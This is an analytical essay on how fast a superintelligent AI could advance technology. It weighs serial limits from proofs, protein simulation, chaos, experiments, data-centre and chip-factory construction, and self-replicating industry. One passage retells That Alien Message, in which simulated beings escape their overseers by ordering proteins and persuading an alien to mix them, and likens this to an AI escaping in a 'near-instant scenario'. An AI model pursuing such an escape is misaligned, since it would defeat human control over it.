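Proofs do have chains of steps that must be completed in order. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes an earlier AI system that formalised a smaller part of the classification. The longest chain in its network of 30,298 statements has 458 levels, and working on independent parts at the same time made the system 4.2 times faster, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. An AI would have to complete each level in about two-thirds of a second to finish all 458 in five minutes. Today's systems are far too slow for that, but no known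 physical law forbids it. Pure mathematics therefore provides little support for the five-minute limit.

### Experiments that people have already run

Outside mathematics, AlphaFold is probably the best example of an AI replacing experiments. A laboratory often needs months to determine the structure of one protein. By 2022 DeepMind had published AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million. Laboratories were adding about 14,000 measured structures a year to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, so measuring as many would have taken them about 14,000 years.

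But AlphaFold learned from that archive, which biologists started in 1971. It held about 170,000 structures by the time DeepMind trained the program. AlphaFold also compares the sequences of related proteins, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. It is less reliable where the data provide little information, for instance about how an antibody attaches to its target.

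AlphaFold therefore shows that an AI can avoid repeating a kind of experiment that people have already run many times. Similarly, for three decades after its last nuclear test in 1992, the United States checked its weapons using simulations, smaller experiments and data from more than 1,000 earlier tests.

This still helps an AI a great deal, because it can use the old data without waiting for them again. A new archive need not take fifty years either. Most protein structures can be measured independently, so with enough laboratories and today's methods, biologists could measure 170,000 of them in not much more time than the slowest one takes. But no archive records how thousands of different anti-ageing treatments affect people over several decades, and building one would take decades even if all the trials began on the same day.

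### When simulation is slower than reality

If the data do not exist, an AI might simulate the experiment instead. Most simulations advance in small time steps, and they run faster than reality if the computer calculates each step in less time than the step covers. A global weather model can use steps of several minutes and calculate ten days of weather in about an hour, roughly 240 times faster than real time.

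Proteins are much harder. In molecular dynamics, a program calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step usually covers about 2 femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second. Steps can't be much longer because the fastest bonds between atoms vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds. Many proteins take a millisecond or more to fold or change shape, and simulating one millisecond takes

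0.001 seconds / (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) = 500 billion steps

These steps form a serial chain. For a small protein in water, typical speeds are roughly as follows.

| Computer | Motion simulated in a day | Time for one millisecond | Compared with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast graphics processor | 1 microsecond | 1,000 days | 86 billion times slower |
| Anton 3, a supercomputer designed for this task | 200 microseconds | 5 days | 430 million times slower |

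Faster chips will not close this gap. To simulate the protein in real time, a computer would have to finish each step in 2 femtoseconds. Light travels 0.6 micrometres in that time, so a signal could not cross a chip.

Takahashi (2023) makes a more general argument in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*. Every physical phenomenon has a time constant, the characteristic time over which it happens. To build better hardware from a new phenomenon, an AI has to test its ideas about it, and the time constant limits how fast those tests can run.

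Takahashi argues that simulation may be faster than real time if the question is how parts with known properties behave together. It is generally slower if the question is about the parts' own properties, because the program then has to calculate at a finer level than the phenomenon being studied. If the underlying process is unknown, the AI also has to try many possible versions of it.

This is a good rule for simulations that follow every step, but researchers can sometimes skip the steps. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. Microsoft's BioEmu generates thousands of likely shapes for a protein in an hour on one graphics processor. Researchers can also run thousands of short simulations at once and combine the results.

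BioEmu was trained partly on over 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular dynamics, which would have taken one graphics processor about 550 years to produce. As with AlphaFold, people had to do slow work first, but here computers did much of it, and many of them could run at once. Models like this are also less reliable for molecules unlike those in their training data, so researchers need new simulations or measurements to check those predictions.

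### How far ahead anyone can predict

Chaos, one of the limits on Amodei's list, makes small errors grow exponentially even when the computer is fast and the laws are known. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it reaches a size L that makes the forecast useless after

T = d × log₂(L/e) days

Since T depends on the logarithm of e, measuring more accurately helps little. If errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half, making the measurements ten times as accurate extends the forecast by five days, and making them a million times as accurate extends it by only 30.

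The real limit is probably tighter, because errors in small features such as thunderclouds grow much faster than errors in large storms. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz calculated that each improvement in detail might extend the forecast by less time than the one before, so even infinitely many would add up to a finite total, like the doubling times in Solomonoff's series. He estimated the limit at two to three weeks.

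Most technology doesn't depend on forecasts of this kind. Engineers can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its chaotically moving molecules, and pilots can correct for a gust of wind after it hits. Chaos is a bigger obstacle when researchers need to predict one particular system and a tiny accident can change the outcome, as a single mutation can in a patient's tumour. They may have to wait and see what happens in that case, but they can often learn the average outcome by studying many cases at once.

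### Whether every idea needs a test

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that even a superintelligence would have to test its conjectures. For example, there are perhaps 10³³ drug-like molecules. Making a promising one takes a chemist days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months more, and clinical trials then take years.

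Luuk's model treats intelligence as skill in choosing what to test. With probability β, an agent picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of all the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that a test succeeds is

π = β + (1 − β)r

Suppose r is 1 per cent. An agent with β = 0.1 succeeds in about 11 per cent of its tests, so it needs about nine for each discovery. A perfect agent, with β = 1, needs only one, so it is about nine times faster. Greater intelligence cannot improve on that, because every discovery still takes one test.

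Luuk also simulated agents whose discoveries depended on earlier ones. The perfect agent needed about nine tests in a row, so it finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit and 902 when each took 100.

The simulations can't show that every discovery needs its own test, because Luuk built that rule into the model. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, and answers the objection with the example of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012.

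The example shows that physicists needed an experiment, but it is weak evidence that the experiment had to take 48 years. For most of that time they had no collider powerful enough, and once they did, they collected the decisive data in a little over two years. Engineers also did not have to wait for the result before improving computers or aircraft. They can build something without confirming every theory behind it, as long as the design is likely enough to work.

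### Designs that need no new physics

Many useful inventions rely only on known physics. The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were already known, and that the difficulty lay in solving the equations. If most technology also relies only on known laws, Takahashi's argument about new physical knowledge applies to only a small part of a century's progress.

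But experiments are sometimes necessary even when the physics is known. In the worst case, exactly describing n interacting particles, each with two possible states, takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and have to find out where those approximations fail. Quantum computers might reduce this problem for some molecules.

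Missing facts are another reason to run tests. A new drug's effects depend on thousands of details of the human body that nobody has measured, even though the drug requires no new physics. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval.

Computer chips are a better case for doing without tests, because engineers already simulate them in detail before manufacture. Even so, Siemens found in a 2024 survey that only about one in seven chip projects worked properly on the first attempt. Many of the failures came from logic errors in the design, which a more careful reasoner could find before the chip was made.

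How much time this saves depends on how reliable the reasoning is. Suppose a device involves 100 design decisions, each with the same independent chance of being right. Engineers could test every decision before making the next, or build the whole device and test only that. If a failed device doesn't show what went wrong, they have to start again, and on average need the following numbers of rounds.

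| Chance that each decision is right | Testing every decision in turn | Testing only the finished device |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111 | about 38,000 |
| 99% | 101 | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1.1 |

Skipping the intermediate tests is hopeless if each step has a 90 per cent chance of being right, but at 99 per cent it cuts 101 rounds to about three. The result for 90 per cent is too pessimistic, since failures usually give some clues. Even so, a moderate improvement in reasoning could remove most of a long serial chain of tests. This is the best reply to Luuk's model, in which even a perfect agent has to test every step.

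It works only where the AI has the data or simulations to be that reliable, which is much more plausible for a chip than for a drug. Someone also still has to make the device and try it at least once. Luuk accepts that if existing knowledge were enough, the bottleneck would move from finding things out to acting on them.

The same thing happens at the end of *That Alien Message*. The senders are slow-witted aliens who are running the human world as a simulation. The humans escape much as the AI does in the near-instant scenario, by ordering proteins from the aliens' laboratories and persuading an alien to mix the vials. The escape takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans, including the time they spend waiting for the vials to arrive by mail.

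## How long it takes to build things

A design for a chip, a power station or a laboratory has to be built before anyone can use it, even if it is certain to work. Builders, unlike researchers, usually know every step in advance, but construction still often takes years. Physical limits account for only some of that time.

### What sets the length of a project

The longest chain of steps that must happen in order sets the minimum time for construction too. Builders can't put up walls until the foundations can carry them, and technicians can't test a cooling system until it has power. Chemistry or heat sets a minimum time for some steps. Ordinary concrete reaches about two-thirds of its design strength in a week, and engineers usually test it for full strength after 28 days. The insulation inside a large transformer has to dry in a vacuum oven for several days.

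The wait for scarce equipment is often much longer. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) describes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Each is the size of a bus and travels in 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. In late 2022, the wait for some chipmaking tools was as long as 30 months, and shipping took very little of that time. Permits can add years before work starts, and commissioning, the final round of tests and adjustments, adds more time after everything is installed.

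Managers can shorten a project by adding shifts or paying suppliers to deliver sooner. In the 1950s, engineers at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand worked out how to do this cheaply. Their method was to find the longest chain of dependent tasks, shorten whichever task on it cost least to shorten, and repeat.

Suppose a building takes 100 days to construct, its power equipment takes 80 days to arrive, and testing takes 30 days once both are ready. The builders charge $1 million for each day they save, and the supplier charges $3 million. Neither can finish in less than 60 days.

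| Length of the project | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 130 days | none |
| 110 days | $20 million |
| 90 days | $100 million |
| less than 90 days | impossible at any price |

The first 20 days saved cost $1 million each. The next 20 cost $4 million each, because the manager now has to speed up both the building and the delivery.

It can be worth paying millions of dollars to finish an AI data centre a day sooner. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks data centre construction through satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including about $30 billion for computing hardware. If that hardware loses its value over five years, each day it sits idle wastes about $16 million.

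### Chip factories and the wafers inside them

Between 1990 and 2020, chipmakers took an average of about 680 days from the start of a factory's construction to the start of production. In Japan the average was about 580 days. In the United States it rose from about 665 days in the 1990s to about 920 in the 2010s. Factories became more complex over that time, but the gap between countries suggests that much of the US increase had organisational causes.

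The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC recently built factories in Japan and the United States. The one in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months from the start of construction to mass production, and the first one in Arizona took about three and a half years. The Arizona factory makes more advanced chips, but TSMC also blamed a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. With today's methods, the minimum might be close to a year, with several months for the foundations and clean rooms and several more to install and calibrate the machines. That is a guess, since no company has tried to build one as fast as possible regardless of cost.

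Even a finished factory takes about three months to make a chip. Each wafer, the disc of silicon that becomes hundreds of chips, goes through 1,000 or more steps. Machines work on it for perhaps a third of the three months, and it waits in queues for the rest.

Chipmakers accept the queues because they want their expensive machines to be busy. In a simple model with random arrivals and job lengths, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average job length, where u is the share of the time the machine is busy. The wait is therefore nine times the job length when the machine is busy 90 per cent of the time, but equal to it at 50 per cent. Real factories schedule their work better, but one whose machines were busy only half the time would still make each chip much faster, at nearly twice the equipment cost per chip. Machines also usually handle wafers in lots of 25, so each wafer waits for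 the other 24. The Japanese company Rapidus plans to avoid this by processing wafers one at a time.

A wafer that went through 1,000 steps of 20 minutes each, with no queues, would take about two weeks to finish. To finish in five minutes, it would have to spend an average of 0.3 seconds on each step, including those that heat it or grow a layer on it.

Engineers starting up a new chip-making process make wafers, look for defects, change something and make more. Each full round takes at least as long as a wafer takes to go through the factory. Six rounds take a year and a half at three months each, but 12 weeks at two weeks each. Engineers already save time by testing a few steps separately, though some defects appear only in the finished chip.

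### Data centres at record speed

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch's range as just over a year to about 3.6 years.

The best-known record belongs to Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024. xAI converted a closed Electrolux factory, so it did not have to put up the building, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, write that the project took 122 days, though they describe it as built from scratch.

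Colossus 2 is a better case to study than its predecessor, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives dates for each stage of construction. Work began on 28 February 2025, when crews started clearing land next to an existing building.

| Date | Days since the start | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 233 | 239 megawatts |
| 6 April 2026 | 402 | 490 megawatts |
| 15 June 2026 | 472 | 946 megawatts |

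These are the dates of satellite images, so each stage may have been ready somewhat earlier. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* quotes analysts who estimated that the first 200 megawatts took six months, compared with around 15 months for rival projects. That fits an image from day 192, which shows enough chillers for 200 megawatts but gas turbines that were not fully connected. The analysts also thought the site could reach a gigawatt three months later, but by Epoch's figures it took about nine more months to come close.

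xAI put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. By generating its own power, it avoided the delay that now holds up many other sites.

### Waiting for power

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, identifies power grids rather than AI chips as the bottleneck. The IEA counted 93 large AI sites that together will need around 50 gigawatts, about Great Britain's peak electricity demand.

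*Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes the problem as one of timing, because companies can build a data centre in about half the time it takes to build the power line that serves it. The table combines O'Sullivan's figures with the IEA's estimates of equipment delays, as reported in *The IEA Weighs in* (currentclimatedp).

| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| High-end memory chips | 1–2 years |
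| A data centre | 2–3 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| A high-voltage line or substation | 4–6 years |
| Gas turbines | 5 years |
| A grid expansion plan | 10–15 years |

Physical limits probably don't account for most of this time. According to O'Sullivan, power transformers used to arrive in 6 to 12 months and now take 24 to 48. The insulation dries as fast as it ever did, so about three-quarters of the wait is time spent in a queue. gentic.news reports that xAI's first site got a 150-megawatt substation in 97 days instead of the usual two and a half years. Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better grid technology and new rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term.

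Construction times for power stations vary just as much. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate about four years to build one that burns fuel such as gas or coal, and about a decade to plan, approve, build and connect a nuclear one. But the Japanese reactor Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, which began commercial operation in 1996, took only four years from first concrete. Vogtle 3, an American reactor of a different design that opened in 2023, took just over ten.

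An AI could not simply eliminate the queues. A company that pays more for a turbine gets it sooner, but another company then gets one later. So one data centre being built far faster than average does not show that all of them could be. To shorten the queue for everyone, manufacturers would have to build more factories, and currentclimatedp reports that they are cautious about adding too much capacity.

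### A data centre without avoidable delays

The first phase of Colossus 2 took 233 days, even though the building already existed. Suppose instead that the designs and permits were finished before work began, all the equipment was waiting next to an empty site, and crews worked day and night. The remaining sequence of steps might look like this:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Levelling the ground and pouring foundations | 7 |
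| Letting fast-setting concrete harden | 1 |
| Putting up prefabricated buildings, chillers and turbines | 10 |
| Installing the computers and connecting them | 19 |
| Flushing the cooling pipes and testing everything under load | 7 |
| Total | 44 |

Only the 19 days come from a real project, the first Colossus, which took that long to go from the arrival of its first rack of computers to the start of training. That is far less than the 150 days Epoch AI normally allows between a finished roof and operation. The other numbers are rough guesses. If they were all wrong by a factor of two, the total would be between one month and a little over two months.

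Finishing the project in 44 days would be about five times faster than the first phase of Colossus 2. With enough crews working side by side, a gigawatt would not have to take much longer than 200 megawatts, which would make construction of the full site about ten times faster. But 44 days is almost 13,000 times as long as five minutes.

The estimate also leaves out the time it takes to make the equipment. Ordering early enough can avoid this delay for transformers, which change little from year to year, but it works less well for chips if AI keeps designing better ones. If a factory started on a new chip when the diggers arrived, the wafers would take three months, and packaging the chips and assembling the computers might take another month. The last two steps on the site would bring the total to almost five months. If the wafers took two weeks and packaging and assembly took one, the total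 would fall to 47 days.

### Instruments that have to exist first

The physicists in Kelly's example, who can learn nothing new without a collider, would also have to wait for one to be built. In December 1994, the council of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), where physicists later detected the Higgs boson. The first beam went round it in September 2008, nearly 14 years later.

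CERN had to pay for the LHC out of a nearly constant annual budget, which set much of the pace of construction. Access to the tunnel also limited the pace, because crews lowered all 1,232 main bending magnets, each 15 metres long, through a single shaft. This took from March 2005 to April 2007, at an average of fewer than two magnets a day, and would have taken less time with more shafts.

The physics of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) also caused delays. Its magnets work at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero, and cooling them takes weeks. Nine days after the first beam, a faulty electrical connection damaged a section of the collider. Engineers had to warm that section, repair it and cool it again, and the LHC did not restart for 14 months. Better checking might have prevented the fault, but once it had happened, faster thinking could not have shortened the time needed to warm and cool tonnes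 of metal.

CERN also saved time by putting the LHC in the 27-kilometre tunnel of an earlier collider. Three boring machines had dug most of that tunnel in about three years. Sixteen machines, two starting from each of its eight access points, would have needed about seven months at the same pace. With unlimited money, a new collider of this size might therefore take two or three years instead of more than a decade. After that, physicists would still have to record enough collisions.

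### What better design could avoid

Making a collider smaller could save more time than digging its tunnel faster. In 2007 physicists at Stanford sent electrons through three kilometres of ordinary accelerator, then doubled the energy of some of them in 85 centimetres of plasma, a gas of charged particles. The beam was not good enough for a collider, because only a few electrons gained that much energy. If an AI solved that problem, colliders might no longer need long tunnels.

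Prefabrication moves work from the site to a factory, where crews can make many parts at once. In Changsha, China, a company put up a 57-storey tower in 19 working days, after spending about four and a half months making the modules. Giga Energy, a manufacturer that builds and tests 45-foot data center units in advance, says in its *AI data center design* that step-by-step site work takes 18 months or more. SynMax's *Data center construction trends* offers some outside support for prefabrication. SynMax tracked 138 projects due in 2025 and found that Meta had completed the fastest one, although Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's. SynMax concludes that the construction method matters more than the company.

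Companies can also reuse what others have built. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that xAI is building a power plant for Colossus 2 on the site of a defunct one. OpenAI's planned data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use a factory's existing substation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Reuse saves years, but the number of empty factories with a large power supply is limited.

A better design can sometimes eliminate most of a physical wait. Concrete gives off heat as it hardens, and engineers calculated that the Hoover Dam would take more than a century to cool if they poured it as one block. They cast it in separate columns and ran cold water through pipes in the concrete, which cut the cooling time to about two years. Heat takes four times as long to escape from an object twice as thick, so many small parts cool much faster than one large one.

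Few individual steps are therefore unavoidable. Builders can use steel instead of concrete, or buy from a factory next door instead of shipping by sea. But they can't get rid of every step. Someone has to shape the material, move it into place and check that the result works, and for anything large, each of these takes hours or days with any known method.

### The argument from slow industries

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that some industries take years to expand, however clever their managers are. They gave AI a 0.4 per cent chance of being able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, partly because this might require so many chips and power stations. They say the wait for chips depends on the size of the order. A customer can rent ten in seconds and buy 1,000 in weeks or months, but an order for ten million would require new factories, which take three to five years.

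Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's main evidence is the chip shortage that began in 2020. In 2021 carmakers lost about 11 million vehicles and $210 billion in sales to it, yet the chip industry could not catch up within three years. They say lack of skill or effort was not the reason. But the carmakers lost those sales, not the chipmakers, who had reason to fear that demand would fall before a new factory opened. So the shortage reflects the risks of investing as well as the time it takes to build.

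They also doubted that AI would remove these limits quickly. They wrote that the first human-level systems would not be omniscient and would be unlikely to immediately solve logistical problems that thousands of smart people had worked on for decades. This is a reasonable argument about early AI and a 2043 deadline, but a weaker one about a far more capable AI in the 2070s.

Chip supply has since grown much faster than the trend they considered aggressive. The data-centre revenue of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had been growing by about 50 per cent a year, a rate they called "blistering". In the next two years it grew more than sevenfold, from about $15 billion to $115 billion. In early 2023 they estimated that Nvidia made the equivalent of about a million A100 chips a year. By June 2026, Colossus 2 alone had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, which are about three times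 as powerful as A100s. That is more than three years of Nvidia's output at the rate they estimated.

Nvidia achieved this growth by selling better chips at higher prices and taking a larger share of existing factory capacity, so the industry did not have to build factories any faster. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for this, estimating that Nvidia could in theory increase production a hundredfold by displacing chips for phones and laptops. Their figure for new factories has also held up fairly well, as TSMC's experience in Japan and Arizona shows. The recent record therefore supports a narrower version of their argument, that an industry can grow very quickly while it can divert existing capacity but slows down once it has to build more.

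An industry that expands far enough also needs more of the machines that go into its factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders observe that companies can do much of this work in parallel, but not when they need one tool to build the next. A chip factory needs lithography machines, their manufacturer needs extremely precise mirrors, and the mirror maker needs its own polishing and measuring equipment. An industry might find enough spare capacity at every link in this chain to double its output, but to grow a thousandfold it would have to expand the links one after another, and the delays would add up.

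## How fast an industry that builds itself could grow

Industries expand slowly today partly because new factories need people to build and run them, and factories can't produce more people. Robots that could do all physical work would remove that limit. They could build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations that the new robots need, and the larger workforce could build still more. Output would then grow exponentially.

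Growing by a factor of F takes log₂(F) doublings. A thousandfold increase takes about ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

| Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| one year | 10 years |
| one month | 10 months |
| one week | 10 weeks |
| one day | 10 days |
| 20 minutes (a fast bacterium) | 3.3 hours |
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes |

The world economy has recently grown at roughly 3 per cent a year. At that rate, it takes 23 years to double and would need more than two centuries to grow a thousandfold.

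More machines let researchers run more experiments at once, even if each one takes as long as before, but they do not by themselves improve technology.

### The first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this kind of growth to start after an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. They describe three stages:

- AI directs human workers, for instance by watching them through cameras and telling them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold.
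- Robots replace the workers. A single robot probably couldn't copy itself, but a network of factories could, with each factory making parts for the others.
- Machines on the scale of molecules take over, because small machines can work faster than large ones.

The tenfold gain in the first stage combines a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. It is probably too high, because some firms do better by employing better workers, whom the first factor already counts. For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways.

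One way to estimate this growth rate is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. Davidson and Hadshar write that US manufacturers produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures should be in trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* show output of $2.67 trillion that year, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* lists $2.81 trillion of capital for makers of nondurable goods alone. The error doesn't change the ratio, which implies that factories take about two years to produce their own value.

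If manufacturers put each new machine to work at once, it would start adding to output before the two-year payback time was over. The doubling time would then be ln 2 (about 0.69) times the payback time, or about 1.4 years before allowing for wear. However, the method treats a dollar's worth of breakfast cereal as equivalent to a dollar's worth of machine tools.

The other way is to ask how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

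That price assumes existing factories, whose owners can spread their cost over many years. If robot makers had to recover the cost of a new factory in one year instead of ten, the factory cost per robot would be ten times as high. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human engineers. They rightly put less weight on this method, because nobody would pay $240,000 for a robot's work once robots were plentiful.

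Their overall estimate is about a year, although they suggest a few years at the end of their appendix. For comparison, the number of robots in the world last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at times doubled about every two years.

### What each industry needs from the others

A better estimate has to track which industries make the machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does this with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Binder finds that if robots replaced workers and production methods stayed as they were in 2017, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing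 for construction delays.

The existing economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and extra factories would have no workers. Binder calculates that the automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* notes that this agrees with earlier estimates, including Davidson and Hadshar's and one from 2001 by the economist Robin Hanson. The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is not independent evidence, because Binder was one of the people who suggested the factory method to them.

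These rates also assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers. Binder estimates that, from this starting point, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

One reader of *Part 1* argued that the long supply chain for computer chips might hold back growth after a few doublings, even if it did not hold back the first. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that chipmakers could allow for long delays by expanding early. Expanding early works if chipmakers know how many machines they will need, but the calculation treats each industry as a single unit, so it could miss a shortage of one specialised tool.

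In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder estimates that existing or older methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Some older methods would help because they used more workers and less machinery. If a 1947 steel mill needed fifty workers where a modern one needs five, but used much less equipment per tonne of steel, the older design would be the better choice once robots made labour cheap.

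### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

*Part 3* also includes a simple model of construction delays. Suppose each unit of machinery produces new machinery at a rate a, but the new machinery takes a time τ to start work. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

A delay that is short compared with the doubling time makes little difference, but when the delay is long, making the machines more productive speeds up growth much less, as these results for a six-month delay show.

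| Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|
| one year | 16 months |
| one month | 3.4 months |
| one week | 2 months |
| one minute | 13 days |

In the last row, each machine is so productive that the stock becomes many times larger whenever a new batch starts work. The doubling time can therefore be much shorter than the delay, as it is for insects that lay hundreds of eggs at a time. But to bring the doubling time down to minutes, builders would also have to shorten the delay. Binder lists hardening concrete and curing furnace linings among the steps that nobody can eliminate from current methods.

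### From one year to one week

Manufacturers usually find ways to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. If costs fall by a fifth each time total production doubles, three doublings cut them roughly in half. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the cost of robots would halve after between one and five doublings, and they put the figure for the economy as a whole at three. If robots cost half as much to make, their number could grow twice as fast.

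If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. After 18 doublings, or 5.9 years, the doubling time has fallen below a week.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Doublings before the doubling time is under a week | Time taken | Growth in the number of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
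| 1 | 6 | 2 years | 64 times |
| 3 | 18 | 5.9 years | about 260,000 times |
| 5 | 30 | 9.8 years | about 1.1 billion times |

Without a minimum doubling time, the middle row would reach infinite speed after six years, for the same mathematical reason as Solomonoff's series. The growth would also need enough energy. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion 100-watt robots, about a billion times as many as the humanoid robots companies had made by 2025.

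If costs halved every three doublings until then, the doubling time would fall to a few hours. If they halved with every doubling, it would fall below a second. No factory could work that fast, so the second result mainly shows that manufacturers could not keep cutting costs at that rate.

The room for growth also depends on the starting size. Humanoid robots start from almost nothing, but the mines, power stations and factories that supply them are already large. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, so reaching 5 per cent of sunlight, or 10,000 terawatts, would take only about nine doublings. If costs halved every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about six and a half weeks. More efficient machines would allow more doublings, but a doubling time of a week looks much harder to reach for industry as a whole than for robots alone. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge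 that other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit their growth.

They base their eventual limit, a doubling time of days or weeks, on animals. Fruit flies grow from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A pair could therefore become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling every day or slightly longer. Rats, a more cautious comparison, can double their numbers in about six weeks.

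Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls comparisons with animals such as flies and rats weak evidence on their own, since nobody knows whether they apply to AI. These animals also eat food that other organisms have made, while a robot industry would have to make its parts from rock, using energy from sunlight.

Hanson reached a similar figure from economic history. In a 2000 paper, he divided the past into periods of hunting, farming and industry. The economy in each period grew roughly a hundred times faster than in the one before, and Hanson suggested that another such jump would shorten the economy's doubling time to days. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that a reliable prediction should rest on how things work rather than on continuing a trend. Two jumps are also little evidence of whether a third will happen or how large it would be.

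### A power supply that doubles in weeks

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* provides the kind of evidence these comparisons lack. It examines how soon a power system could generate the energy needed to build another like it. Epoch AI says it could think of no other public example of someone working through the engineering of a future technology with explicit assumptions about AI.

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, because manufacturers build panels to last for decades. In an industry that doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts a year is good enough. Binder's design is a thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and its light-absorbing layers are a thousandth of a millimetre thick in total. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron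 ore into iron, supply power at night.

For a system that sends its power 1,000 kilometres, Binder calculates the following limits.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, batteries and power lines | 7 days |
| The same, plus time to make and install them | 9 days |
| Energy to make them and to build the factories | 13 days |
| The same, plus all the delays | 16 days |

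An aluminium smelter shows why the energy used to build factories matters when an industry grows very fast. Binder's example takes 2.6 terajoules to build and uses 62 terajoules a year to produce 810 tonnes of aluminium. In about 16 days, it uses as much energy making aluminium as it took to build. Over a normal life of several years, the construction energy is a tiny fraction of the total. If the industry doubles every 16 days, however, the average smelter is only 23 days old, and building smelters adds about 70 per cent to the energy needed for each tonne.

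Chemistry and daylight set some of the delays. Copper refining takes about a week because the metal forms unwanted spikes if the current is too high. Solar panels finished at sunset have to wait until morning to generate power. The shortest doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days across four versions of the design, and it stays at or below about a month even if every link in the supply chain adds twelve days of transport.

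The design still depends on technology that nobody has used on this scale. For example, the battery's catalyst has to last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. The calculation also covers only power. Binder thinks it plausible that robots, vehicles and chips, which need longer supply chains, would limit growth more. So the result shows only that energy need not prevent an industry from doubling in weeks.

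Such growth also could not last long on Earth. By Binder's figures, covering all the land would produce about 6,000 terawatts, or 330 times the world's current power use. Reaching that level would take about eight and a half doublings, or four and a half months at 16 days each. People would presumably stop it long before then. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* by Trammell and Korinek makes the general point that explosive growth can continue only until something like land or energy runs short.

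### Molecular manufacturing

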